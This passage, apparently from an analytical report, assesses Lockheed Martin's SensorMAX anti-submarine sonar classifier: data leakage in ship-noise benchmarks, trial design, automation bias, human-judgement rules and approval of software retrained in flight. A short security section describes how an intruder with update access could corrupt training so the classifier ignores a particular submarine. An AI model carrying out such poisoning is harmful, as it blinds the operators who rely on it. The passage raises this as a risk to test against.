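Ordinary ships are also far more common in some places than in others. Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, analysed 908,072 recordings from 38 hydrophone deployments off Atlantic Canada. The share of recordings made with a ship within 50 kilometres, according to AIS, ranged from 0.49 per cent at one deployment to 99.8 per cent at another. They warn that a single threshold chosen from the pooled data may not suit every region. By the same reasoning, a threshold that works well off Hawaii may need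 changing in a busy strait, where far more freighters could set off false alarms.

### When test recordings overlap with training recordings

Data leakage, an overlap between the examples used to train a model and those used to test it, inflated the VTUAD score.

Hashemi and colleagues, at the American software company Kitware, released UniqueShip in September 2026 to deal with this problem. It contains 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels and 977 hours of background sound. The recordings come from two hydrophones about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver, and span 2016 to 2023. The researchers used AIS to identify each vessel.

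No vessel, and no day's background sound, may appear in both the training data and the test data. The researchers applied this rule to two older collections as well as their own. Each time, they trained the same kind of network, one that had first learned from photographs, and compared the result with an ordinary random split:

| Collection | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy without shared vessels |
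|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

The 67 per cent was the best score any of their networks achieved on UniqueShip without leakage. The networks had to sort sounds into cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background, so random guessing would get 20 per cent.

The score on VTUAD fell furthest partly because its random split scattered one-second clips across the training and test sets, whereas the DeepShip split at least kept each recording whole. Some of the fall also reflects a shortage of ships. The version of VTUAD that the researchers used has only five tankers and nine passenger ships, and a network learning what tankers sound like from four of them will struggle with the fifth. Still, VTUAD's ready-made split also gives 89 per cent, so anyone who used the collection as supplied would have got the inflated score.

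Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. On UniqueShip with a random split, a network called ViT came first with 84 per cent, just ahead of one called Swin. When the training and test sets shared no vessels, Swin led by 67 per cent to 65. Both gaps are small, and the second is within the normal variation between runs, but many people would have picked ViT because of the first.

Recording more vessels improves accuracy more than recording the same vessels for longer, and the gap grows with each doubling. At the rates the researchers found, sixteen times as many ships would add about ten percentage points to accuracy, while sixteen times as many hours from the same ships would add only three to five. This is a problem for a navy, because recording one submarine for longer is much easier than finding fifteen others to record.

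Hashemi and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first would name a ship correctly, using facts about the ship instead of its sound. Guessing "correct" every time would have been right 62 per cent of the time. Using the ship's distance from the hydrophone barely improved on that, though all the recordings were made within two kilometres. Using the ship's identity and one other fact, such as its length or speed, raised the figure to between 76 and 78 per cent. Some ships are consistently easier to classify than others. If submarines differ in the same way, a trial against one submarine could make the software look much better or worse than it usually is.

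UniqueShip is still easier than a real search in some respects. It leaves out recordings with two or more ships within two kilometres, whereas a sonobuoy near a shipping lane may pick up several vessels at once. Its background sound comes from times when AIS showed no ship within eight kilometres. The researchers also acknowledge that some leakage may remain, because they split the recordings by ship but not by date.

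DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work through its MARINA programme (Maritime Acoustic Recognition and Identification with Novel Algorithms). According to Kitware's *Advancing Undersea Soundscape Awareness* (2025), the company is using the money to build foundation models for underwater sound, including versions small enough for undersea drones. It also plans tools that let users adapt a classifier to their own sounds in real time, which is very close to what SensorMAX does. These researchers have good reason to want such systems to succeed, which makes their warning about inflated scores more persuasive.

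Other groups have had the same problem. Soti and colleagues scored 99 per cent on ShipsEar with a small network, but they could not tell whether clips from the same recording were in both the training and test sets. They also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95 per cent on DeepShip. Their network scored 99 per cent on the recordings it was trained on but only 62 per cent on the rest, and the original publication left out too many details for them to explain the gap.

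Spadon and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested whether a model could detect a ship's presence at hydrophone stations absent from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.66 with a random split and 0.61 on new stations. Both scores are poor, partly because a ship 50 kilometres away may be inaudible, so leakage had little performance to inflate.

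### Retraining and testing on the same submarine

Suppose the ground operators record a submarine at 10:00 and retrain the classifier, and at 10:30 it raises an alert for the same submarine, in the same water and with the same buoys. By UniqueShip's standard, this test cannot show whether the software would recognise a different submarine.

The crew might reasonably reply that it doesn't need to, because they are hunting this submarine and, if they lose it, they want to know when it comes back. Sunil Tyagi makes a similar argument in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*. He criticises his field for sorting ships into types when the practical question is often whether a listening station has heard a particular vessel before. A classifier that has learned the submarine's individual quirks works for that purpose. It may not even matter if the classifier has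 learned something about the day's water, provided the water stays the same until the helicopter lands.

I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but recognising one vessel again is harder than it sounds.

 

Tyagi tested his network on 40 ships by giving it a recording of one passage of a ship and having it search 98 candidates for another passage of the same ship. The network ranked the right ship first in 25 per cent of cases and in the top ten about half the time. An automated method that only matched tones ranked the right ship first in 26 per cent of cases. Before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage, the network's share of correct first choices was 16 percentage points higher.

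He then retrained the network with recordings of 90 ships from another set of hydrophones. On a list of 97 passages, the correct one typically rose from about 25th place to about 8th, but the whole improvement came from ships in the retraining data. For seven ships he held back, the network did no better than chance. Such retraining may help a crew recognise a submarine it has already recorded, but there is little reason to expect it to help with one the crew has not recorded.

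A vessel can also sound different within a day. When Tyagi tested a handful of boats from ShipsEar, his network gave two passages of the same boat slightly lower similarity scores, on average, than passages of different boats. He attributes this mostly to what the boats were doing, such as arriving, manoeuvring or waiting. The evidence is weak, with only fourteen test cases, but it suggests that if a submarine's captain slows down after hearing a sonobuoy hit the water, the submarine may no longer match the sound that SensorMAX's operators labelled.

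The right test depends on what Lockheed Martin wants to claim:

| Claim | Where the submarine sound in the test should come from |
|---|---|
| The software can find this submarine again during the flight | Later in the flight, from other buoys, after a change of speed |
| The software will recognise this submarine next month | Another day and another stretch of sea |
| The software can recognise this type of submarine | A different submarine of the same type |

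Each test also needs plenty of sound in which the submarine is absent. If the retraining at RIMPAC worked as described, it could support the claim in the top row. The seven-and-a-half-minute figure may not support much more than that, because a training target is built to make prescribed sounds. If the team had trained the software on an earlier run with the same kind of target, the trial would have resembled a test on a recording used to train it.

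### A trial that would settle the matter

Sonobuoys broadcast by radio, so two helicopters can receive the same ones. One crew could use SensorMAX while the other worked without it, with the same submarine, water and moment of first contact. The crews would then swap equipment for the next run, so that differences in skill didn't bias the comparison. Both would need the same number of feeds. If the crew with the software had eight buoys and the other had the older limit of four, the extra buoys alone could explain an earlier detection.

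Some runs should use SensorMAX with retraining switched off. Lockheed Martin presents retraining in flight as the main advance, but the software might save as much time by monitoring every feed with the classifier it had at take-off. Knowing this would be useful before anyone pays for data links and ground stations.

The operators should include veterans and newcomers, to show whether a newcomer with the software can match a veteran without it. A past test comparing two versions of A-RCI also used operators of varying skill, and it controlled for the characteristics of the target, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports DOT&E (IDA, 2015). Earlier comparisons had typically relied on only a few encounters with submarines, and the Navy published their results long after the software was in service.

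Neither crew should know whether a submarine is coming. An operator who expects one will accept weaker evidence, which shortens the time to detection and raises the number of false alarms. An umpire could draw lots for the time and direction of the submarine's arrival, and leave the submarine out of perhaps a third of the flights. On those flights, the crews would encounter only the usual freighters, fishing boats and whales, and the umpire would count both the software's alerts and the contacts the crews reported.

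The trial would also need several submarines and several kinds of sea, because success off Hawaii in July would be weak evidence that the system works in the North Atlantic in winter. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) describes ship classifiers that are nearly perfect when the recording conditions stay the same but lose ten percentage points or more when the distance or the shape of the seabed changes. At a minimum, the submarine should pass both above and below the layer of mixed water near the surface, and the crews should search both a shipping lane and a quiet area.

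Before the first flight, the organisers should write down when the clock starts, how many false contacts per hour are acceptable, and how to score a run in which the crew never finds the submarine. This last rule can reverse the result. Suppose the crew without the software finds the submarine in all ten runs, taking 25 minutes on average, while the crew with it finds the submarine only in the six easiest runs, taking 15 minutes on average. Comparing average detection times would favour the crew with the software by ten minutes, even though it missed the submarine in four runs. IDA (2013) describes such failures as "important test results", and statistical methods can treat each one as a detection time longer than the run instead of leaving it out.

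The number of runs needed depends on how much luck affects the times. If the difference between the two crews has a standard deviation of 15 minutes from run to run, the average after four runs will typically be off by about 7.5 minutes, which is as large as the saving. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true saving of 7.5 minutes, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the organisers need about 7.8 × (15 / 7.5)² ≈ 31 paired runs. If the standard deviation were 30 minutes, they would need about 125.

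Thirty-one runs with real submarines would be expensive, and the Navy struggles to provide submarines and crews even for testing its own sonar. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) reported that the Navy had only partly completed a laboratory test of two new versions and had not tested them at sea, because the fleet could not make ships available in time. DOT&E also described a test at sea in May 2013 in which a submarine's towed line of hydrophones broke down. New software does not always help either. According to the same report, the office had concluded in 2012 that an upgraded sonar performed no differently from earlier versions in the areas it tested.

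Most of the runs could be done in a laboratory. In June 2018, according to DOT&E, the Navy began comparing two versions of A-RCI by playing recordings of real foreign submarines to sailors from the fleet. Lockheed Martin and the Navy could do the same with the sonobuoy recordings from RIMPAC, if they kept them. Operators who had not taken part in the exercise would listen to the same hours with and without SensorMAX, with recordings from days when no submarine was there mixed in. This would provide the missing detection times and false alarm rates without another flight. Laboratory runs could not show whether an earlier alert leads a crew to drop its next buoys in a better place, so a smaller number would still have to be done at sea.

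## From an alert to a decision to attack

An earlier alert helps a crew only if they can locate the submarine before it has gone. When SensorMAX flags a sound, the crew knows which buoy picked it up and what label the software gave it. They still have to find out where the source is, whether the label is right and whose submarine it is.

### Fixing the position

The sensor operator first checks the waterfall display for the buoy that triggered the alert, to see whether the lines match the alert's label. Clear propeller and machinery tones may take half a minute to check, but faint ones may need several more minutes of sound, which uses up some of the time the alert saved.

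If the operator agrees with the software, the crew crosses bearings from two buoys to get a rough position. They then drop more buoys close to that position, where an error of a few degrees matters less. The dipping sonar can narrow the position further. On the MH-60R this is the Airborne Low-Frequency Sonar, an active sonar designed for initial detection and tracking, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin selects Thales to supply ASW sonars*. The distance to the submarine is the speed of sound multiplied by half the time the echo takes to return, so an echo that arrives after four seconds comes from 3,000 metres away. The distance and the direction of the echo together give the submarine's position. Because the pulse reveals the search, a crew may hold it back until they are ready to attack.

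Some helicopters can also carry a magnetic anomaly detector, which senses how a steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The detector works only at short range, so it is better for confirming a position than for searching. It would not detect a decoy that only imitates sound. Few American MH-60Rs seem to have the new digital version. According to Lockheed Martin (2025), a September 2024 contract covered 20 kits for Australia, six for the US Navy and two for the US Navy Reserve to evaluate, with options for more.

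The crew then has to classify the contact. Navies traditionally grade contacts as non-submarine, possible, probable or certain, and sound alone rarely justifies the top grade. Even a contact graded certain may be a submarine from an allied navy or the crew's own, as every submarine at RIMPAC was. Commanders therefore keep track of where friendly submarines are and tell aircraft where they may not attack.

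In peacetime the crew would normally only follow the submarine. In war, a commander, who may be on a ship rather than in the helicopter, decides whether to attack. The commander acts under rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may use their weapons.

| Step | What the crew relies on | SensorMAX's part |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the sound | Sonobuoys and the operator | Monitors the feeds and flags sounds |
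| Checking the alert | The operator and the waterfall display | Supplies the label that the operator checks |
| Fixing the position | Bearings, more buoys, dipping sonar, magnetic detector | None that Lockheed Martin has described |
| Classifying the contact | All the sensors, plus the positions of friendly submarines | Provides one piece of evidence |
| Deciding to attack | A commander and the rules of engagement | None |
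| Attacking | A torpedo | None |

Lockheed Martin says that this kind of software speeds up the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This is reasonable if the early steps are the slow ones, because the later steps can't begin until those are finished. But the time Whitfield gave Fabey, seven and a half minutes, covered only initial detection, and nobody has published a time for the whole sequence.

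### What seven and a half minutes are worth

A submarine travelling at 8 knots covers one nautical mile in seven and a half minutes. Suppose it passes a buoy and moves out of range before anyone reacts. The crew hunting it knows where it was but not which way it went, so after time t at speed v, it could be anywhere in a circle around that point with area π(vt)².

If the crew reacts after 20 minutes, the circle has a radius of 2.67 nautical miles and covers about 22.3 square nautical miles. If they react after 12.5 minutes, the radius is 1.67 miles and the area about 8.7. The next table gives the areas for other speeds, in square nautical miles:

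| Submarine's speed | Area after 12.5 minutes | Area after 20 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 knots | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 knots | 3.4 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| 8 knots | 8.7 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| 12 knots | 19.6 | 50.3 | 30.6 |

The earlier reaction shrinks the circle by 61 per cent at every speed, but the number of buoys a crew needs depends on the circle's actual area. With buoys that each detect a submarine at 1,000 metres, as in the earlier example, covering the 8-knot circle takes at least 10 buoys after 12.5 minutes and at least 25 after 20. A helicopter might manage 10 but would struggle with 25. At 3 knots, the crew would need at least two or four buoys respectively, and could manage either.

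A slow submarine also stays within range for longer. Passing directly under such a buoy, it remains in range for about 8 minutes at 8 knots but for nearly 22 at 3 knots. An operator who took 20 minutes to notice the slower submarine might still have it on the screen, in which case the circle would not have begun to grow. Submarines that are trying to hide usually go slowly, so the 8-knot case is rather flattering to the software. (A slow submarine is also quieter, which shortens the time in range.)

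The calculation assumes that the crew knew exactly where the submarine was at the start. If they knew its position only to within a mile, the faster reaction would shrink the 8-knot area by 47 per cent and the 3-knot area by 34 per cent. But bearings and shifts in pitch often give the crew some idea of the submarine's course, in which case they need to search only part of the circle.

A crew can dismiss a false alert at the screen in perhaps half a minute. But if they fly out to investigate and spend 15 minutes and four buoys on a fishing boat, they lose the time saved on two real contacts. In those 15 minutes, a real submarine moving away at 8 knots would get two nautical miles farther away.

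### When operators trust the software too much, or too little

People tend to check a usually reliable aid less, which researchers call automation bias. A sonar operator might miss a submarine because the software raised no alert, or accept a false alert despite signs on the waterfall display that it was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harm from such errors, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. People still dispute whether over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran.

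The task in one mine-hunting experiment was fairly close to the helicopter operator's. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a digitally inserted mine. In some rounds, software drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine, and it classified 83 per cent of the images correctly.

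Without the software, the students were right 70 per cent of the time in their first round and 84 per cent in a later one, after practice. With it they scored 81 or 82 per cent, depending on its setting, so the software did not improve their results even though it was fairly good itself. If the software and the students had made unrelated mistakes, a student who weighed its advice perfectly would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Their mistakes probably overlapped, since a faint mine is hard for both to detect, but the students still seem to have wasted some of the advice.

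One setting raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. The other raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Students who did not know about the change in setting reported mines more readily when the software was set to do so. Those who knew the false alarm rate used much the same standard for reporting a mine under both settings, and they also trusted the software more.

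Telling a helicopter crew the false alarm rate would be easy, but each retraining in flight may change it, and nobody on the ground is likely to have measured the new rate before sending the update. Like the uninformed students, the crew could then be adjusting their own standard to a program whose behaviour has changed.

These were students looking at one still picture at a time. The case for an aid is stronger when there is too much to watch. Software doesn't get tired or bored, and with eight feeds it can pick up a brief clank on one display while the operator is looking at another. *Automation*, an experiment in which people had to notice events while doing other tasks, found that they responded correctly 88.7 per cent of the time with an aid and 83.7 per cent without one. The improvement came from events that the aid handled correctly. When the aid failed to report an event, people using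 it were more likely to miss the event than people working without one.

An operator under pressure may check even less. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people who compared faces with the help of a recognition system relied on it more when they had less time. Most failed to correct its errors. A wrong answer from the system reduced their accuracy by 31 per cent under low time pressure, 45 per cent under medium and 44 per cent under high. The system made only two errors at each level, and these differences were not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that people rely on an aid more when hurried, but it only hints that they accept more of its errors.

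Operators can also ignore good advice. *Leaving money on the table* reports that 127 people tested with an aid fell furthest short of the best possible use of it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This is a problem for SensorMAX because operators most need help when a submarine is faint and the sea is noisy. A veteran might dismiss a correct alert because nothing is visible on the waterfall yet. A newcomer has less experience and is probably more likely to accept a wrong alert.

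Conditions that make a target hard for a person to recognise often make it hard for the software too. The periscope simulator in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reproduces this with a ship-recognition aid that is always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. An operator who learned to trust such an aid on clear days would accept its wrong answers in fog, when it is hard to check them through the periscope. The sonar equivalent would be a classifier that performs well on loud, nearby submarines and badly on distant ones.

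Showing operators the reasons for an alert seems to help more than showing how confident the system is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles used automated advice more accurately, and reached correct decisions faster, when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. Seeing the system's confidence did not improve their accuracy. This is a reason for SensorMAX to list the tones behind a label, as Zhang and colleagues' system does.

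Leaving people a real task may also keep them alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who had full automation with pilots who controlled the weapon themselves after a computer found and identified the target. The second group responded faster to a monitoring task. An MH-60R crew with SensorMAX divides the work similarly, but a submarine hunt lasts hours, so the operator has far more time to lose concentration.

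### The rules on human judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on how much of an attack a machine may carry out. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

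The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such systems need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and point out possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

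The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and SensorMAX, a program that labels sounds, is arguably not a weapon system on its own. But the MH-60R carries torpedoes, so the Navy could treat the software as part of an armed helicopter. That would make it a component of a semi-autonomous system, because it identifies potential targets and people choose among them. The senior review does not apply in either case. The RIMPAC flights didn't count as fielding, because the directive's definition excludes exercises and experiments.

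The difference still matters, because semi-autonomous systems have to meet requirements on testing, training and design. The controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and give them clear feedback on the system's status. Training has to cover the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Testers must also confirm that any AI in the system can be reprogrammed quickly with new data, a requirement SensorMAX looks well placed to meet.

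The helicopter's torpedo homes in with its own sonar after it enters the water. The same directive accepts homing weapons as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the target the operator selected. For the torpedo, that depends on the crew having fixed the submarine's position properly. A crew that dropped it into a 22-square-mile circle and let it search would have a hard time meeting the condition, even if the original sound had been labeled correctly.

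The same classifier could become part of an autonomous weapon. Lockheed Martin says SensorMAX could run in the air, at sea or on land, and its announcement anticipates crewed and uncrewed craft working together. If the Navy put the software on an uncrewed vessel that launched a torpedo whenever a score passed a threshold, the whole system would need senior approval, even if the classifier hadn't changed.

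On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also holds commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations such as preventing unauthorised surveillance.

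CSIS wants the new version of the directive to cover software as well as drones and missiles. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon includes any program that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude SensorMAX. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", and an alert from SensorMAX could lead to one. The narrower wording is more workable, because the broader wording could also cover a weather forecast. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse.

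Other governments express much the same idea in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy of "appropriate human oversight" and a joint statement in which 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In November 2026 governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

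A Senate committee approved its own rules for autonomous weapons in the summer, while the House version mostly told the Pentagon to update the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the path to final passage as uncertain. The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects whether service members keep essential skills, which bears more directly on sonar operators than the weapons rules do. An operator who has always had SensorMAX may never learn to read a waterfall display well enough to overrule the software, and the commander would then be relying on a human check that adds little to the software's label.

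## Approving and buying software that changes in the field

Military software normally reaches the fleet in fixed versions. Testers try each version, an official approves it, and crews use it until the next release. SensorMAX, however, can be retrained two or three times during a four-hour flight, so a helicopter can land with a different classifier from the one it had at takeoff.

If twenty helicopters flew once a day and each received two updates per flight, the Navy would have to approve 14,600 new classifiers a year.

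Retraining is also a simpler change than rewriting code. A new classifier is a list of numbers that a computer can compare with the old list. During the trials, Lockheed Martin's programmers also rewrote the data pipeline and the operators' screens. New code can fail in ways unrelated to sonar, such as freezing a display or opening a security hole, so a quick approval scheme for classifiers should not cover overnight code changes.

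### What exactly to approve

The Navy could keep approving every version separately. Commanders would then know the false alarm rate of the classifier their crews were using, and both helicopters in a search would have the same version. If something went wrong, investigators could find out which software was running.

The drawback is that even a one-day review would outlast the flight. But the delay may matter less than it seems, because much of an in-flight update's value lies in the next encounter. If that encounter is several days away, a classifier that testers approve overnight would help almost as much as an in-flight update, but a six-month approval would take too long.

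Alternatively, the Navy could approve the retraining procedure once and let operators use it within set limits. The Pentagon already does something similar for computer security. A program normally needs an "authority to operate" before it runs on a military network. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes a route for buying software that allows a continuous authority, so a team can release new versions without seeking approval each time. For SensorMAX, the limits might allow operators to change only the final classifier and require a second person to confirm each label.

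Testers can measure how reliable the retraining procedure is by repeating it. They could take a merchant ship that the classifier was not trained on, treat it as the new target, retrain, and check the result on recordings from another day. If 300 independent trials produced no bad classifier, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below 1 per cent. At five minutes each, the retraining would take 25 hours, and the UniqueShip collection has thousands of vessels to choose from. The procedure might still fail more often with submarines than with merchant ships, or when a tired operator runs it at sea.

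Automatic checks would let the ground station test every update without waiting for a reviewer. In the earlier example, the library holds a thousand embeddings for each of twenty classes. Scoring all of them with a new 21-class classifier takes about 320 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The station could then block any update that made the software noticeably worse at recognising an old class or raised more false alarms on recordings of empty sea.

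Such a check is weak evidence about the new class, because the only recordings of the new submarine may be the ones the operators have just labelled. If they have labelled a fishing boat as a submarine, the update can still pass. Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If a bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, an operator who adjusts the classifier and submits five bad versions has about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent.

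A combination would probably work best. The Navy could approve the procedure, run the automatic check before each update, and have the new version expire when the helicopter lands. Testers would examine the new version properly before any other crew used it. The Navy could also approve the temporary version for a narrower job, such as flagging one sound if it returns during the same flight. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes certification for particular tasks among its methods.

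### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI. Operational tests show whether a system works for its ordinary users in realistic conditions. The manual focuses on software that learns from labelled examples, so it suits SensorMAX well. It excludes generative AI. The manual implements a broader instruction on testing. As of June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no replacement for that instruction.

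The manual does not forbid retraining, even in the middle of a test. Test plans must state when, how and how often engineers train the model, and which checks follow. Testers must automate as much as they can and support a way to return to an earlier version. Managers must also decide in advance what would trigger new tests after the system enters service. Under a separate Department of Defense guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), evaluation should also continue as developers refine a model. The manual does not prescribe any one of the approaches above, and the Navy could probably satisfy it with a well-designed version of any of them.

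Its strictest requirement is that testers keep an independent set of examples that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must cover both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Keeping the test data separate should prevent the kind of data leakage that inflated the published scores on ship noise. But it makes an automatic check harder to arrange, because the ground station would need the secret recordings to test each update. If Lockheed Martin's programmers worked there, the Navy would have to seal the recordings inside a program that reported only pass or fail.

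Under the manual, testers are also supposed to help shape contracts so that they get access to the training data, the model's design and the numbers it learned in training. Lockheed Martin has published none of these. It could show them to the Navy in confidence, but the Navy has more power to insist on this before it buys than afterwards. For now the manual probably doesn't apply to SensorMAX, because it covers systems the Pentagon is acquiring and Lockheed Martin has been developing this one on its own account.

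An office that set out to buy SensorMAX would find the wider instructions incomplete. Lugo and Davis, at Purdue University, took two imaginary programmes, an AI system that recommends targets and an ordinary flight planner, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software-buying route. For each of five concerns, such as data rights and human oversight, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no usable direction. The rules dealt consistently with general cybersecurity, but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to manage a decline in its performance, and how to trace it back to its data.

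Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps. The researchers' list of the main documents omits Manual 5000.101, so the gap in testing rules may be narrower than they suggest. But they compiled the list from official repositories, and a busy programme office could also overlook the manual.

The leaders of the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, want faster approval. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and it stated that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also threatened to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. That gives the organisers of an exercise like RIMPAC a reason to welcome SensorMAX even if the Navy does not intend to buy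 it.

### A smaller test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, issued the manual and would be the natural judge of whether the Navy had tested SensorMAX properly. It has since lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work he called redundant or not required by law, which he estimated would save $300 million a year. Its civilian posts fell from 126 (20 of them vacant) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

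GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and some programmes outside their expertise. The group responsible for naval warfare was cut from 15 authorised civilian posts to 6, and was back up to 8 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, though not all of that drop is lost oversight, because some of the programmes had ended or merged with others.

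SensorMAX might never join that list, particularly if the Navy bought it through the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Members of the test office told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

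The Navy's own operational testers could still assess the software, as the manual expects, but the public would be less likely to learn the result. By the end of July, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, and two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders know that the Navy struggled to test the A-RCI submarine sonar because DOT&E reported it publicly. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

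### The case for buying it now

Lockheed Martin's engineers argue that the usual process would have produced SensorMAX much later and probably in a worse form. Whitfield told Laird that paying for the work themselves let them move "much, much faster" than waiting for a formal Navy programme. They could plan around the exercise calendar instead of the budget. Bringing programmers to the trials let them fix faults overnight, such as the inadequate network path. A conventional programme might have found these faults only after the Navy had paid for the equipment.

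Whitfield would like more exercises to which a company can bring something "50 percent ready" and see what breaks. Part of this has independent support from GAO, which in December 2025 criticised the Pentagon's test policies for largely failing to provide for early involvement of testers or repeated rounds of testing in the buying routes that take most weapons spending. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to Warren's letter.

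The engineers complain mainly about delays after a successful trial. Ziemba described seeing a capability work against live targets and then go back into the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, a process that takes years. Whitfield, who considers SensorMAX ready for real operations now, prefers the approach of Special Operations Command, which buys equipment for the special forces. He compared that approach to microlending, in which small, quick loans allow business that a bank would take too long to approve.

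An ordinary upgrade to the same helicopter gives some idea of the usual pace. A $99.5 million order for Lockheed Martin to modernise the MH-60R's radar data processor runs until April 2031, according to Defence Blog's *MH-60R Seahawk gets nearly $100M radar brain upgrade*. That job is much bigger than adding a classifier, but if SensorMAX took even half as long, many more of the veteran operators would retire before it arrived.

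Delay does harm that test reports don't show. If newer operators are as weak at passive sonar as Whitfield believes, crews will keep missing submarines while officials study a tool that might help. A mistake might also be fairly easy to correct, because the operator keeps the waterfall display and could ignore the software or go back to an earlier version.

### The case for taking longer

Reverting to an earlier version helps only if the crew notices a problem, and they get no warning when a classifier labels a submarine as a freighter. Independent testers deliberately look for such failures, while a team demonstrating its own product has less reason to. The trials also show little about how the system would perform on a long deployment without the programmers.

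Security is another reason to take time. To retrain the software in flight, people on the ground need a way to change what runs on the helicopter's mission computer. An intruder who gained that access could disable the classifier or train it to ignore a particular submarine. Encryption and Fuse's equipment reduce the risk, but reviewers need time to look for weaknesses in new code, and they get hardly any when it is rewritten overnight. The Department of Defense manual calls for tests against attacks on the AI itself, including deliberate corruption of training data. Lockheed Martin has not reported any such test.

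The company's investment paid for development, but the Navy would have to pay to keep the system running. It would need ground stations, data links and people who can label sounds, and it would have to repeat many of the tests whenever Lockheed Martin changed the foundation model. It would also have to pay for programmers. If each cost $400,000 a year, an invented figure, sending two with each of ten deployed ships would cost $8 million a year. Without programmers, the Navy would be buying something different from what it tried at RIMPAC.

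Self-funding also affects who controls the software. The US government normally gets narrower rights to software that a company developed entirely at its own expense, so the Navy might be unable to modify the foundation model or hire another firm to do so. Changing suppliers would also make all the Navy's classifiers useless, because they are tied to the foundation model, but the Navy could train replacements from the original recordings and labels. Owning the recordings and labels outright would be the Navy's best protection, and ownership would be easiest to negotiate before crews came to depend on the system.

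These are good reasons not to equip the whole fleet yet, but much weaker reasons to do nothing. The Navy could buy SensorMAX for one squadron, involve its own testers from the start, and have every in-flight update expire on landing. That would give Lockheed Martin the quick, small commitment Whitfield wants, and the Navy would learn what the system costs to run without the company's programmers.

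### What the Navy has decided
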